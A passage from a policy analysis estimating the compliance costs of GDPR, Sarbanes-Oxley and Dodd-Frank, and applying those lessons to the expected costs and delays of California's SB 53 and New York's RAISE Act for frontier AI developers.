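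The reply also weakens two other pieces of evidence. Janßen and colleagues found that the apps that left had received few updates, and that apps requesting sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, left at almost twice the rate of others. They took this to mean that developers had decided compliance wasn't worth the cost. But Google was removing outdated apps and apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy, so its cleanup would have produced the same patterns.

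The decline in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number also fell by about half in Apple's store. The decline began in both stores before May 2018, which may be because developers anticipated the law or because the app market had matured.

Janßen and colleagues collected more direct evidence by surveying 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably reduced the number of apps, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the loss of a third of the store's apps, or how much of the 47 percent decline in new apps it caused.

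### Venture investment

Start-ups also found it harder to raise money. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that after the GDPR took effect, European ventures closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to ventures in the United States and the rest of the world. The declines were largest for new, data-related and consumer companies. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* put the relative fall in investment at 36 percent.

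In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to deals in US ventures, and the amounts fell by 13 percent. For European investors, the estimated declines were 13 and 4.5 percent, neither statistically significant. Deals combining American and European investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly with a European investor in the lead.

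Uncertainty could explain this pattern. An investor in California would have more trouble than one in Berlin judging whether a German start-up complied. Start-ups often rely on large platforms' compliance methods, and many platforms announced theirs only around the deadline. Two of the four economists had support from Data Catalyst, an industry-backed group, but an opponent of the law would not have wanted the weak result for European investors.

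Comparing Europe with the United States can exaggerate the loss from the GDPR. Suppose each region has 100 deals a year and the GDPR leads investors to move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States has 110, so European deals have fallen by 18 percent relative to American ones, although Europe lost only 10 percent of its deals and the combined total stayed the same. The shift is a real loss for Europe, but it shouldn't be counted as a loss of innovation worldwide.

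### Web vendors and the return to normal

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing to the sites as a user in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, particularly Google and Facebook, and market concentration among vendors rose 17 percent.

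Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where websites still had 6 percent fewer links and concentration was 6 percent higher. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports the same rebound.

The rebound could mean that the cost was temporary, but there are two other explanations. The use of vendors had been growing for more than a decade, so even after it returned to its May 2018 level, it may still have been lower than it would otherwise have been. Regulators also issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to using more vendors once they saw that nobody was being punished.

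Other effects grew with time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and finds that weekly visits were 5 percent lower three months after the GDPR and 10 percent lower after 18 months. The smallest sites lost the most, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained visits. The decline deepened with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline. An analyst who stopped measuring after a few months would have overstated the lasting effect on vendors and understated the effects on visits and data storage.

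Concentration is also a poor measure of total burden, because when a website switches from a small advertising company to Google, Google gains part of what the small company loses.

### Why budgets would not have predicted the losses

Surveys of GDPR spending produced large and inconsistent estimates. Demirer and colleagues collected surveys with averages of $3 million, $5.5 million and $13.2 million per company, and a range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. Ernst & Young estimated that the world's 500 biggest corporations would spend $7.8 billion in total, an average of $15.6 million each.

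The typical company can't be spending as much as these averages. The GDPR affects more than 20 million companies, and if each spent $1.7 million, the total would be more than $34 trillion, far more than the EU produces in a year. The €18.1 billion estimate comes to roughly €900 per company if divided among 20 million. The surveys evidently reached companies large enough to have a privacy budget.

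The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020. An official assessment prepared for the state's attorney general in August 2019 forecast an initial compliance cost of about $55 billion, or 1.8 percent of the state's output. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18 percent a year, almost the same share as the European estimate. The match is a coincidence, because the California figure covers initial costs, while the European one leaves out fixed costs. A full account would need both kinds of cost.

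It would have been hard to predict from these figures that American-led deals would fall by a fifth and new apps by half, partly because a budget records only the spending of companies that stay and comply. Suppose that of 100 small apps on the market, 40 earn $1,000 a year, 40 earn $4,000 and 20 earn $20,000, and that developers withdraw any app that earns less than the cost of compliance.

| Yearly compliance cost per app | Apps that comply | Total spending | Profit lost on withdrawn apps | Burden |
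|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 60 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| $5,000 | 20 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

When the cost per app rises from $2,000 to $5,000, total spending falls while the burden nearly doubles. A survey of the remaining developers would record the lower spending but miss most of the damage. Average profits among surviving companies similarly leave out the companies that did not survive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2.1 percent fall in technology companies' profits after the GDPR, which it calls real but modest. It describes the heavier cost for small companies as the more robust finding.

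Another explanation for the gap between spending and losses is that the estimated losses are too high. Google's cleanup inflates the figure for apps, and deals that moved to America inflate the figure for investment. Even so, the German developers' answers show that spending data miss some real losses.

### Gains in privacy and demand

Companies' losses included the ability to use data in ways people hadn't agreed to. About 50 percent of new apps requested at least one sensitive permission before the GDPR and 44 percent afterwards. The share was already falling, and when Janßen and colleagues allowed for that trend, their estimate of the drop due to the GDPR fell from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports fewer trackers on websites, including sites intended for people outside the EU, and less sharing of user identities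 between companies.

Better privacy can help companies too. Demirer and colleagues cite one study in which the average value of data for advertising rose and another in which ads became better targeted. Li, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Information Systems Research*) found more foreign apps among the top apps in the EU after the GDPR, contrary to the belief that privacy rules hinder digital trade. The GDPR may have reassured users and made them more willing to try foreign apps. This finding is compatible with a fall in the total number of apps, since popular foreign apps can gain while small ones disappear.

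The GDPR required companies to report data breaches in many cases, and regulators received 89,271 reports in its first year, compared with 945 in the six months before it. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (2019) calls this increase the clearest sign of the law's effectiveness. The increase shows that companies obeyed the reporting duty, but not that fewer breaches occurred.

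*Data Protection by Platform* (Krämer 2026) finds that unlawful data processing by mobile apps is still widespread in the EU. The measured costs therefore come from a law that many companies only partly follow, and stricter enforcement would probably increase both the burden on companies and the privacy gained.

### Which findings apply to AI rules

The GDPR affects apps and start-ups because it covers very small companies, for which a fixed cost can exceed the profit on a product, and because it changes the product by limiting what a company can do with data. Of the German developers who relied on advertising, 38 percent reported lower revenue under the GDPR.

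California's rules on automated decisions partly resemble the GDPR. They exempt most small companies, but the right to opt out can change a deployer's product, and evidence from the GDPR suggests that some deployers will drop automated decision tools or never introduce them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have neither feature. They mainly require a few very large developers to publish and report information, without restricting what their models can do. A two-person company doesn't have to consider these laws when deciding whether to launch a product. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 47 percent fall in new apps as a forecast of their effects.

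The maximum penalties also differ. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $400 million under the GDPR and $1 million per violation under SB 53. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share, and Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue. A site earning 2 percent of its revenue in Europe could lose twice its European revenue in one fine. SB 53's flat penalty gives a large AI developer much less reason to be that cautious.

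A law restricting the data that developers use to train models, like the opt-out duty that California dropped from its draft rules, would be closer to the GDPR, even if it covered only large companies. Data and computing make up about 12 percent of the average software company's costs. If they made up 60 percent of an AI developer's costs, the same 5.3 percent increase in their combined price would raise its total costs by about 3 percent, five times the effect on the average software company. Because companies can't easily replace data with computing, they would probably also buy less computing.

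## What financial rules cost companies

Studies of the GDPR mostly measure different effects of the law, such as stored data, missing apps and lost investment, so one result is a poor check on another. For two American financial laws, researchers have estimated the cost of the same rules in several ways, which allows a better check. Estimates for one of them, the Dodd-Frank Act, range from no detectable cost to almost a tenth of a bank's profits.

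Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its most expensive part is Section 404, which covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year. Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to test them and give an opinion, which is called attestation.

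Whether a company needs attestation depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of $75 million or more have needed it since 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept postponing the duty for smaller companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.

### A forecast of $91,000 per company

In 2003 the SEC expected its new rule on internal controls to cost $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, according to GAO. In a memo behind the estimate, the SEC (2003) assumed that staff at each of 13,632 companies would spend 278 hours a year preparing, reviewing and filing the new disclosure. The estimate works out to $327 an hour, so it probably included some outside fees. But writing the disclosure is a small part of the work. A company first has to document and test its controls and repair the ones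 that fail, and then pay its auditor to test them again.

In a later SEC survey, companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported spending a median of $510,000 (Ewens, Xiao and Xu 2022, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*). That is more than five times the forecast, and the real gap was probably wider because the forecast was an average that included far larger companies.

The SEC misjudged how much work each company would have to do. It knew how many companies filed annual reports, so it did not make the error in quantity that Harrington and colleagues found in many of the forecasts they checked. Some of the first-year work was what the SEC later called "deferred maintenance," such as documenting controls that companies should already have documented.

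### The auditor's bill

Public companies disclose what they pay their auditors, so researchers can check this part of the cost without a survey. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold in the years when only those above it had to comply with Section 404. These companies should otherwise be similar, so the rule is the most likely cause of any jump in fees at the threshold. Iliev found that Section 404 raised audit fees by 98 percent. Ewens and colleagues apply that percentage to the $135,000 that a company of this size typically paid before the act, which gives an extra $132,000 a year.

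Two other figures are close to Iliev's. Audit fees at companies of this size rose by a median of $140,000 after the act, and companies in the SEC's survey reported a median of $150,000 for attestation. So companies don't seem to have exaggerated much when they reported costs they had invoices for. The remaining $360,000 or so of the $510,000 is mostly staff time and outside help, which nobody outside the companies can check.

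More recent increases are larger in dollars but smaller in percentage terms. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) covers 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. This implies earlier fees of around $1.7 million, so these companies were much larger than the ones near the cutoff Iliev studied.

The first-year increase is an imperfect measure of what attestation costs. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, when some companies paid their auditors to examine the controls early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. But companies often lose the exemption because they have grown, and auditors charge bigger companies more anyway. GAO found that audit fees were 19 percent higher for companies without the exemption, after allowing for revenue. GAO cautions that its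 sample doesn't represent all public companies.

Compliance costs can also rise when the law stays the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the federal board that inspects auditors, but the board's officials said its standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right if auditors now collect more evidence to satisfy inspectors. This company may be unusual, since an annual industry survey found that companies' internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023.

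### Staying under $75 million

Ewens and colleagues estimated the whole cost, including staff time, from companies that bunch just below the threshold. These companies paid out more in dividends and share buybacks and replaced the lost equity with debt. They were also more likely to release bad news, which would lower the share price, in the quarter used to measure their float under SEC rules. The economists found no change in investment or operations.

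Too much debt is costly, so the equity a company gives up indicates what it would pay to avoid the rule. In simplified form, the yearly cost is

k = A × z × (1 − T / z)²

where T is the threshold, z is the float the company would choose without the rule, and A depends on its borrowing costs and other finances. Ewens and colleagues estimated that a company with a natural float of $94.5 million would be indifferent between complying and staying below $75 million. For that company, k is $122,000 a year. The figure also includes the cost of filing reports sooner, which the same threshold required.

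The squared term makes the result sensitive to small errors. If the indifferent company's natural float were $85 million and A stayed the same, the cost would be only $36,000. Another bunching study, by Dharmapala, put the net cost of attestation for companies near the threshold at $4 million to $6 million in present value. At the 7 percent discount rate that Ewens and colleagues use, that equals $280,000 to $420,000 a year. The two bunching estimates therefore differ by a factor of two to three and a half.

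| Method | Yearly cost per company | What it includes | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC forecast, 2003 | $91,000 on average | Mostly the work of preparing the report | Far too low |
| SEC survey, floats of $75–250 million | $510,000 median | Staff, outside help and audit fees | Too high if companies count shared costs or want relief |
| Iliev's comparison at $75 million | About $132,000 | Audit fees only | Too low for the full cost |
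| GAO, companies losing the exemption | $219,000 median rise | Audit fees in the first year | Too low for the full cost, though growth inflates it |
| Bunching, Ewens and colleagues | $122,000 | All costs minus the company's own benefits | Too low as a measure of spending |
| Bunching, Dharmapala | $280,000–420,000 | The same, for attestation | Uncertain |

The $122,000 bunching estimate is slightly less than the auditor's extra bill alone. If both figures are right, the benefits of compliance to the company must be worth about as much as all the staff time it takes. But the estimate is at least as likely to be too low, because many managers may not have thought of lowering the float or may have found it too much trouble. Ewens and colleagues adjust for companies that can't respond, but only approximately.

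The same research includes a small comparison of what companies said about filing deadlines with what they did. Before the SEC shortened the deadlines for annual and quarterly reports in 2002, 46 companies with public floats of about $75 million estimated what the change would cost them. The estimates ranged from $12,500 to $5 million, with a median of $125,000. From 2007, companies with floats below $700 million got up to 15 more days to file than those above. Yet Ewens and colleagues found no bunching of companies around $700 million until 2012, when other exemptions began to depend on the same threshold. Companies of that size evidently put little value on the extra days, though a smaller company with fewer accountants might value them more.

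### How much of the fall in listings the rules explain

The number of American companies traded on stock exchanges has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to around 4,000 now, according to Columbia Business School. Republicans in Congress have long suspected that Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act contributed to the decline. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Ann Wagner asked whether the act's most burdensome provisions were "merely discouraging companies from ever going public" (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*).

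The published version of *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) puts the total cost of three sets of disclosure and governance rules at 4.3 percent of the median public company's market value. But the study found that these costs explain only a small part of the decline in listings. According to Columbia's summary, they account for 7.3 percent of the fall in initial public offerings (IPOs).

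The underlying numbers in the 2022 draft come from 21,066 companies with venture capital. After 2000, such a company had an average chance of 0.95 percent of going public in a given year. Without Sarbanes-Oxley, the chance would have been only 0.96 percent, because many of the candidates were small enough for the exemption. Without any of the estimated costs, it would have been 1.4 percent.

Opponents and supporters of the rules could both cite these estimates accurately, because removing all the costs would raise the number of IPOs by almost half, but the rules explain less than a tenth of the decline. The draft's figures imply that the yearly chance of an IPO was about 7 percent before 2000, and removing the costs would raise it only from 0.95 to 1.4 percent. Ewens attributes more of the decline to private funding, which lets companies grow without selling shares to the public.

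Ewens and colleagues found no significant effect on companies' decisions to leave the stock market. A company considering leaving has already paid the set-up costs and can't recover them. But in 2006 the RAND Corporation concluded that higher costs were prompting more small companies to go private, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. Small companies still expected to have to comply within about a year, so some may have left to avoid the set-up costs.

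### Banks that stop at $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra requirements on banks above two asset thresholds. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests (simulations of how they would survive a crisis), accept a cap on their debit card fees, and report to a new consumer protection agency. Banks with more than $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan for their own orderly failure.

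Banks responded by staying smaller. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) found that for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion before the act and 0.42 after it. They found no comparable drop at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began.

To turn this into a cost, the economists treated the rules as a tax on profits. The tax rate that leaves a bank indifferent between complying and shrinking is

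τ = 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d), with d = ln(q / T)

where T is the threshold and q is the size the bank would choose without the rules. The estimated q at the lower threshold is $10.97 billion, so d is 0.093 and τ is 0.4 percent. It may seem odd that a bank would give up almost a tenth of its assets to save 0.4 percent of its profits. But a bank near its preferred size has to pay more for each additional dollar of funding, so the last billion dollars of assets adds very little profit.

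The second threshold added 0.11 percent, for a total of 0.52 percent. A bank with $50 billion in assets earns about $800 million a year, so the rules cost it $4.16 million, enough to employ 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each. Firms that borrow from banks lost an estimated 0.02 percent of their output because banks lent less.

Congress loosened these rules in 2018, which gave the economists a way to check the method. The estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared, as expected if the method works. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because only six quarters of data followed the change. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, where the cap on debit card fees still applied.

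### What the banks said

Alvero and colleagues compared their result with other estimates, converted to shares of a bank's yearly profit.

| Method | Cost | What it includes | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank Director* magazine, ten banks | 9.9% | What the banks reported | Too high |
| American Action Forum | 1.8% | Costs taken from the Federal Register | Uncertain, as it depends on agencies' forecasts |
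| Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis | 1.1% | New staff at community banks | Uncertain, as it depends on the number of hires |
| JPMorgan and Citigroup | 0.9% | What two very large banks reported | Uncertain for other banks |
| Expenses before and after the act | No significant rise | Costs recorded in banks' accounts | Too low |
| Bunching | 0.41% above $10 billion, 0.52% above $50 billion | Rules that begin at the thresholds, minus benefits to the bank | Too low for the whole act |

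For a $50 billion bank, 9.9 percent of profits is about $79 million, or 19 times the bunching estimate. In *Avoiding a Future Bank Collapse* (2023), Columbia Business School concluded that banks exaggerate their regulatory costs and described the 1.8 percent as a figure that banks reported, but Alvero and colleagues list it as a calculation from the Federal Register. Only two of the four outside figures come from banks' own reports. One covers ten banks, and the other is less than twice the bunching estimate.

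The estimates also cover different things. Bunching reflects only the duties that start at a threshold, while a bank answering a survey may include everything in Dodd-Frank, or even older rules it associates with the act. The bank will probably also report what it spends without subtracting what it gains. Banks were lobbying for relief, so exaggeration surely explains some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

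The comparison of expenses could not have detected a cost as small as the bunching estimate, so it does not show that the rules cost nothing. For a $10 billion bank, the bunching estimate is about $660,000 a year. The estimated change in administrative expenses has a standard error of 0.018 percent of assets, which is $1.8 million for such a bank, or nearly three times the bunching estimate.

### Why behavior and accounts disagree

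A company's accounts leave out several costs that affect its decisions. Managers spend time on auditors and regulators instead of the business. Disclosure may give competitors useful information. A capital requirement makes a bank raise money from shareholders when it would rather borrow, which is costly but never appears as a compliance expense. Banks that shrink to avoid the rules report no compliance expense, though they have given up profitable loans. All of these costs affect bunching.

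Cost estimates based on companies' behavior can also be lower than the costs companies report. Software used to comply with Section 404 often serves other purposes too, as GAO notes, and a manager who attributes its full cost to the rule overstates the incremental cost. Estimates from bunching are also net of any benefits to the company, such as cheaper capital, while surveys cover only spending.

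A revealed cost is better for predicting whether companies will grow, merge or leave a market because of a rule, while a budget is better for predicting how many lawyers and auditors they will hire. A legislature needs both, because wages and fees are real costs even when the company gets something in return.

### How the cost changes with size

Using the SEC's survey, Ewens and colleagues found that the cost of complying with Section 404 is proportional to a company's float raised to the power of 0.456. A company with ten times the float of another therefore pays about 2.9 times as much (10^0.456 ≈ 2.9), which is less than a third as much per dollar of float. This relationship holds even if companies exaggerated their costs, provided large and small ones exaggerated by about the same proportion.

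In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue averaged $1 million to $1.3 million in internal costs for Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, while those above $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million. Costs were also higher at companies with more locations, averaging about $700,000 for those with one and $1.6 million for those with ten or more.

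The most quoted comparison is less informative. GAO found in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion, according to Fox News. But the smallest companies did not yet have to comply with Section 404, so most of that difference probably reflects the cost of any audit.

Small banks often complain about compliance costs, but the surveys of community banks that Alvero and colleagues collected, including a Mercatus Center survey of 200 small banks, produced no usable cost figure. The Minneapolis estimate, based on the cost of hiring additional staff, shows why a bank's size matters. Suppose new rules force every bank to hire one compliance officer at $80,000, and every bank earns 1.6 percent of its assets.

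| Bank's assets | Yearly profit | Cost of one compliance officer |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.8 million | 10% of profit |
| $500 million | $8 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $80 million | 0.1% |

A large bank would need more than one new officer, so the real difference is smaller than the one in the table. But a bank can't easily hire an officer for a tenth of a full-time job, so the smallest banks may have to pay for more compliance work than they need.

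Exemptions change this pattern, as Trebbi and colleagues suggested. After Sarbanes-Oxley, costs rose sharply relative to profits at companies with floats between $75 million and $700 million, while smaller companies were exempt from the most expensive part. But in testimony to the House in June 2025, Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) argued that size-based exemptions target the direct costs of compliance, while important indirect costs may arise at companies of any size.

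### What companies and investors get in return

The main benefit of Section 404 should be more reliable accounts, and the evidence for this is suggestive. GAO examined 100 restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Among companies exempt from attestation, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and a serious weakness in them, compared with 59 percent of the others. Exempt companies also issued 62 percent of all restatements in 2023.

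The exemption may not be the cause, because exempt companies are usually smaller and younger. In SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, 2.5 percent of the smallest companies, which were exempt, made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7 percent of medium-sized companies that had to get attestation. The rate was 4 percent among "emerging growth companies," recently listed companies that are exempt for up to five years. If attestation prevented most errors, the medium-sized companies should have had a clearly lower rate than the smallest ones.

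Auditors also miss many weaknesses in companies' financial controls. In one sample that GAO cites, 66 percent of the companies that later had to correct their accounts had first received a favorable opinion on their controls.

Investors seem to value the extra disclosure. Several studies in GAO's review found that emerging growth companies sold their shares at a larger discount when they went public, or had a wider gap between buying and selling prices, than comparable companies under the full rules. When an exempt company raises money, it may therefore lose some of what it saved on auditors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment* (2018) notes that the rule could even lead companies to invest more by making capital cheaper.

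*SOX after Ten Years*, a research review by Coates and Srinivasan, found that the quality of financial reporting appears to have risen, but that the evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused this is weak. It also found the research on the act's net effect on society inconclusive. The benefits probably offset part of the cost, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### What this means for a $500 million line

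The evidence on company size supports reserving the heaviest duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If the duties cost a developer with $500 million in revenue $1 million a year (0.2 percent of revenue), and that cost rose with size as Section 404 costs do, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would pay $2.9 million (less than 0.06 percent).

Any threshold can discourage growth, but a revenue threshold should do so less than one based on public float or bank assets. A listed company can lower its float by borrowing to buy back shares, without changing its business. Revenue is much harder to manipulate, as Ewens and colleagues point out, so an AI developer would have to turn away customers to stay below the threshold. A bank with about $10 billion in assets may also be close to its preferred size, while a fast-growing developer is far below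 its own and would lose much more by holding back.

A temporary exemption would further weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold. Emerging growth companies lose their status after five years even if they stay small, so staying small only postpones the duties. A state could also wait a year or two after a developer passes $500 million before applying the heavier duties.

Exempting companies by revenue also assumes that those below the threshold pose less risk. Financial restatements were most common among young companies with light duties. A well-funded young AI developer could train a very capable model before it had many customers. The exemption would then spare it the heaviest duties when its safety procedures were least mature.

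Sarbanes-Oxley is most useful as a guide to the cost of outside audits. SB 53 resembles Section 404(a), since developers assess their own risks and report on them, while the audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires from 2028 resemble Section 404(b). In a 2013 survey that GAO analyzed, auditors' fees made up almost half of the total cost of Section 404 for companies that needed attestation. At that ratio, an outside audit would cost a developer almost as much as its own assessment. It could cost more at first, because financial auditors already knew their clients' books, while the auditors of AI developers would start with little such knowledge.

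The cost of an AI audit law would depend heavily on the auditing standard. In 2007 regulators rewrote the standard for Section 404 to remove procedures they considered unnecessary, and by 2013 GAO had found that attestation costs had declined since 2004 for companies of every size. This did not require Congress to amend Section 404, so an estimate based only on the text of an AI audit law could be much too high or much too low.

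## Whether frontier safety laws slow AI development

A safety law can slow AI development by diverting people and money from research, or by making developers release finished models later. It can also slow other companies' adoption of AI, which is the effect that the surveys of European businesses mostly recorded. A law may have one of these effects without the others, so each needs its own measure.

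| Effect | Useful measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Less research | Incremental compliance cost as a share of the research budget | Time spent waiting |
| Later releases | Days between the end of a developer's own tests and the release | Research that continues in the meantime |
| Slower adoption | Models withheld from a market, and the share of businesses using AI | Whether a safety law is the reason |

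### The Future Society's estimate from 2023

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives one of the few detailed estimates of what a safety law would cost the developer of a large general-purpose model. The estimate is based on Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft of the duties, which the nonprofit considered the strictest version then under negotiation. The final act imposes different duties, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

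The Future Society counted only work that developers weren't already doing. It assumed that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need five extra staff for three months of internal evaluation, at San Francisco salaries. Three operations and legal staff would earn €200,000 a year each and two researchers about €425,000 each, so the three months would cost roughly €362,500. Larger models would need longer evaluations. It also assumed that outside experts would charge $3,000 a day and that the chance of failing the first outside evaluation would rise from 10 percent for the smallest models to 90 percent for the largest.

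| Training operations | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total investment in the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €0.51 million | €0.16 million | €0.36 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
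| 10²⁶ | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

From the first row to the last, investment grows 33-fold while compliance costs grow by only 72 percent. The fall in compliance costs as a share of investment therefore depends on the assumption that a much larger model needs only somewhat more testing.

The investment figures also make the compliance share look smaller, because they include the full price of the chips even though a developer can reuse them. If OpenAI had spread the cost of GPT-4's hardware over four models, the share would have been 0.70 percent instead of 0.22 percent, which is still small. The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules, but compliance costs would have to be much higher than it estimated to take up a large share of a developer's resources.

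The estimate's more serious gap is that its 0.07 percent counts salaries and fees for the evaluations but no other cost of a delayed release. The Future Society assumed that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need more than five months of internal evaluation and three months for each outside evaluation, with a second outside evaluation almost certain. Article 28b would have required developers to comply before putting a model on the market, so evaluations that started only after training ended could have held up the release by months.

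### A worked example for 2026

A similar calculation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act needs new numbers, so this one assumes a developer with $20 billion in revenue in 2026 and a $10 billion research and training budget. Every figure in the table is an assumption, and the total costs are meant to be on the high side.

| Work | Yearly cost | Share the developer would do anyway | Incremental cost |
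|---|---|---|---|
| Ten compliance and legal staff at $400,000 | $4 million | 25% | $3 million |
| Ten researchers who test models and write up results, at $1 million | $10 million | 80% | $2 million |
| Computing for the tests | $4 million | 75% | $1 million |
| Outside lawyers and evaluators | $2 million | 50% | $1 million |
| Total | $20 million | 65% | $7 million |

The incremental cost is 0.035 percent of revenue and 0.07 percent of the research budget. If the developer had done none of this work voluntarily, the laws would add the full $20 million, or 0.2 percent of the research budget. They would have to cost $100 million a year, about 14 times the incremental estimate, to reach 1 percent of that budget.

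The voluntary shares are the least certain inputs. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of SB 53 as codifying practices the major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that the requirements largely matched its own. But developers differ in how much they test, and without the law, one might later have cut its testing to keep up with a competitor. In that case, the law's added cost and its effect on safety would both grow over time.

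Rinehart (2025), an opponent of the RAISE Act, arrived at a much lower figure. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart asked language models how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the then-current version of the bill, which required regular outside audits. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $843,000. Rinehart presented the hours as a burden that policymakers shouldn't dismiss, but the bill applied to developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train. The width of the range is a better argument against the bill, because it suggests that even a careful reader couldn't tell what it would require.

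Skilled researchers may be scarcer than money. In the worked example, the laws take two researchers away from other work. If the developer has 1,000 researchers and progress slows in proportion, a year's progress takes about 18 hours longer. The true effect on capabilities is probably smaller, since progress also depends on chips and the two researchers might have been moved from other safety work.

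Costs of this size also can't raise prices enough to noticeably slow adoption. If the developer passed on the whole $7 million, a $20 subscription would cost less than a cent more.

### How many developers the laws cover

Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no official list exists to check this against. Brookings also says that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold, whereas Epoch AI counts three that do by May 2026. The estimate of five to eight is still plausible as a count of developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

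A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold also has some duties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework. The law also counts computing used for later fine-tuning, so a start-up that heavily modifies a very large open model might need legal advice on whether it has become a frontier developer.

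RAISE, as amended, shares SB 53's thresholds and should cover almost the same large companies. Older descriptions of the act may describe the version the legislature first passed, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue, and carried penalties of up to $30 million. New York will have an exact count of the companies covered once large developers register.

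The number of frontier developers will probably grow as computing gets cheaper. Training with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, when policy researchers proposed that threshold, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million in 2026. Most of the new developers would still fall below the revenue threshold and so avoid the heaviest duties.

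If the two laws cost each of eight companies $7 million a year, the total would be $56 million a year. That is close to the roughly $45 million a year that California forecasts for its automated-decision rules ($448 million over ten years), but that cost is spread over 5,233 businesses.

### Publishing a report or waiting for approval

SB 53 and RAISE require a developer to publish a report by the day it releases a model. Staff can write the report while others finish testing. If the report takes w days to write and the tests take t days, the delay is

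max(0, w − t)

A report that takes three weeks to write doesn't delay a model that needs six weeks of testing anyway, unless the writing can only start after the tests end.

A law that requires approval works differently, because the developer can't control how long the regulator takes. If a review takes r days, the chance of one refusal is p, and fixing the problem takes f days, the expected delay is

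r + p(f + r)

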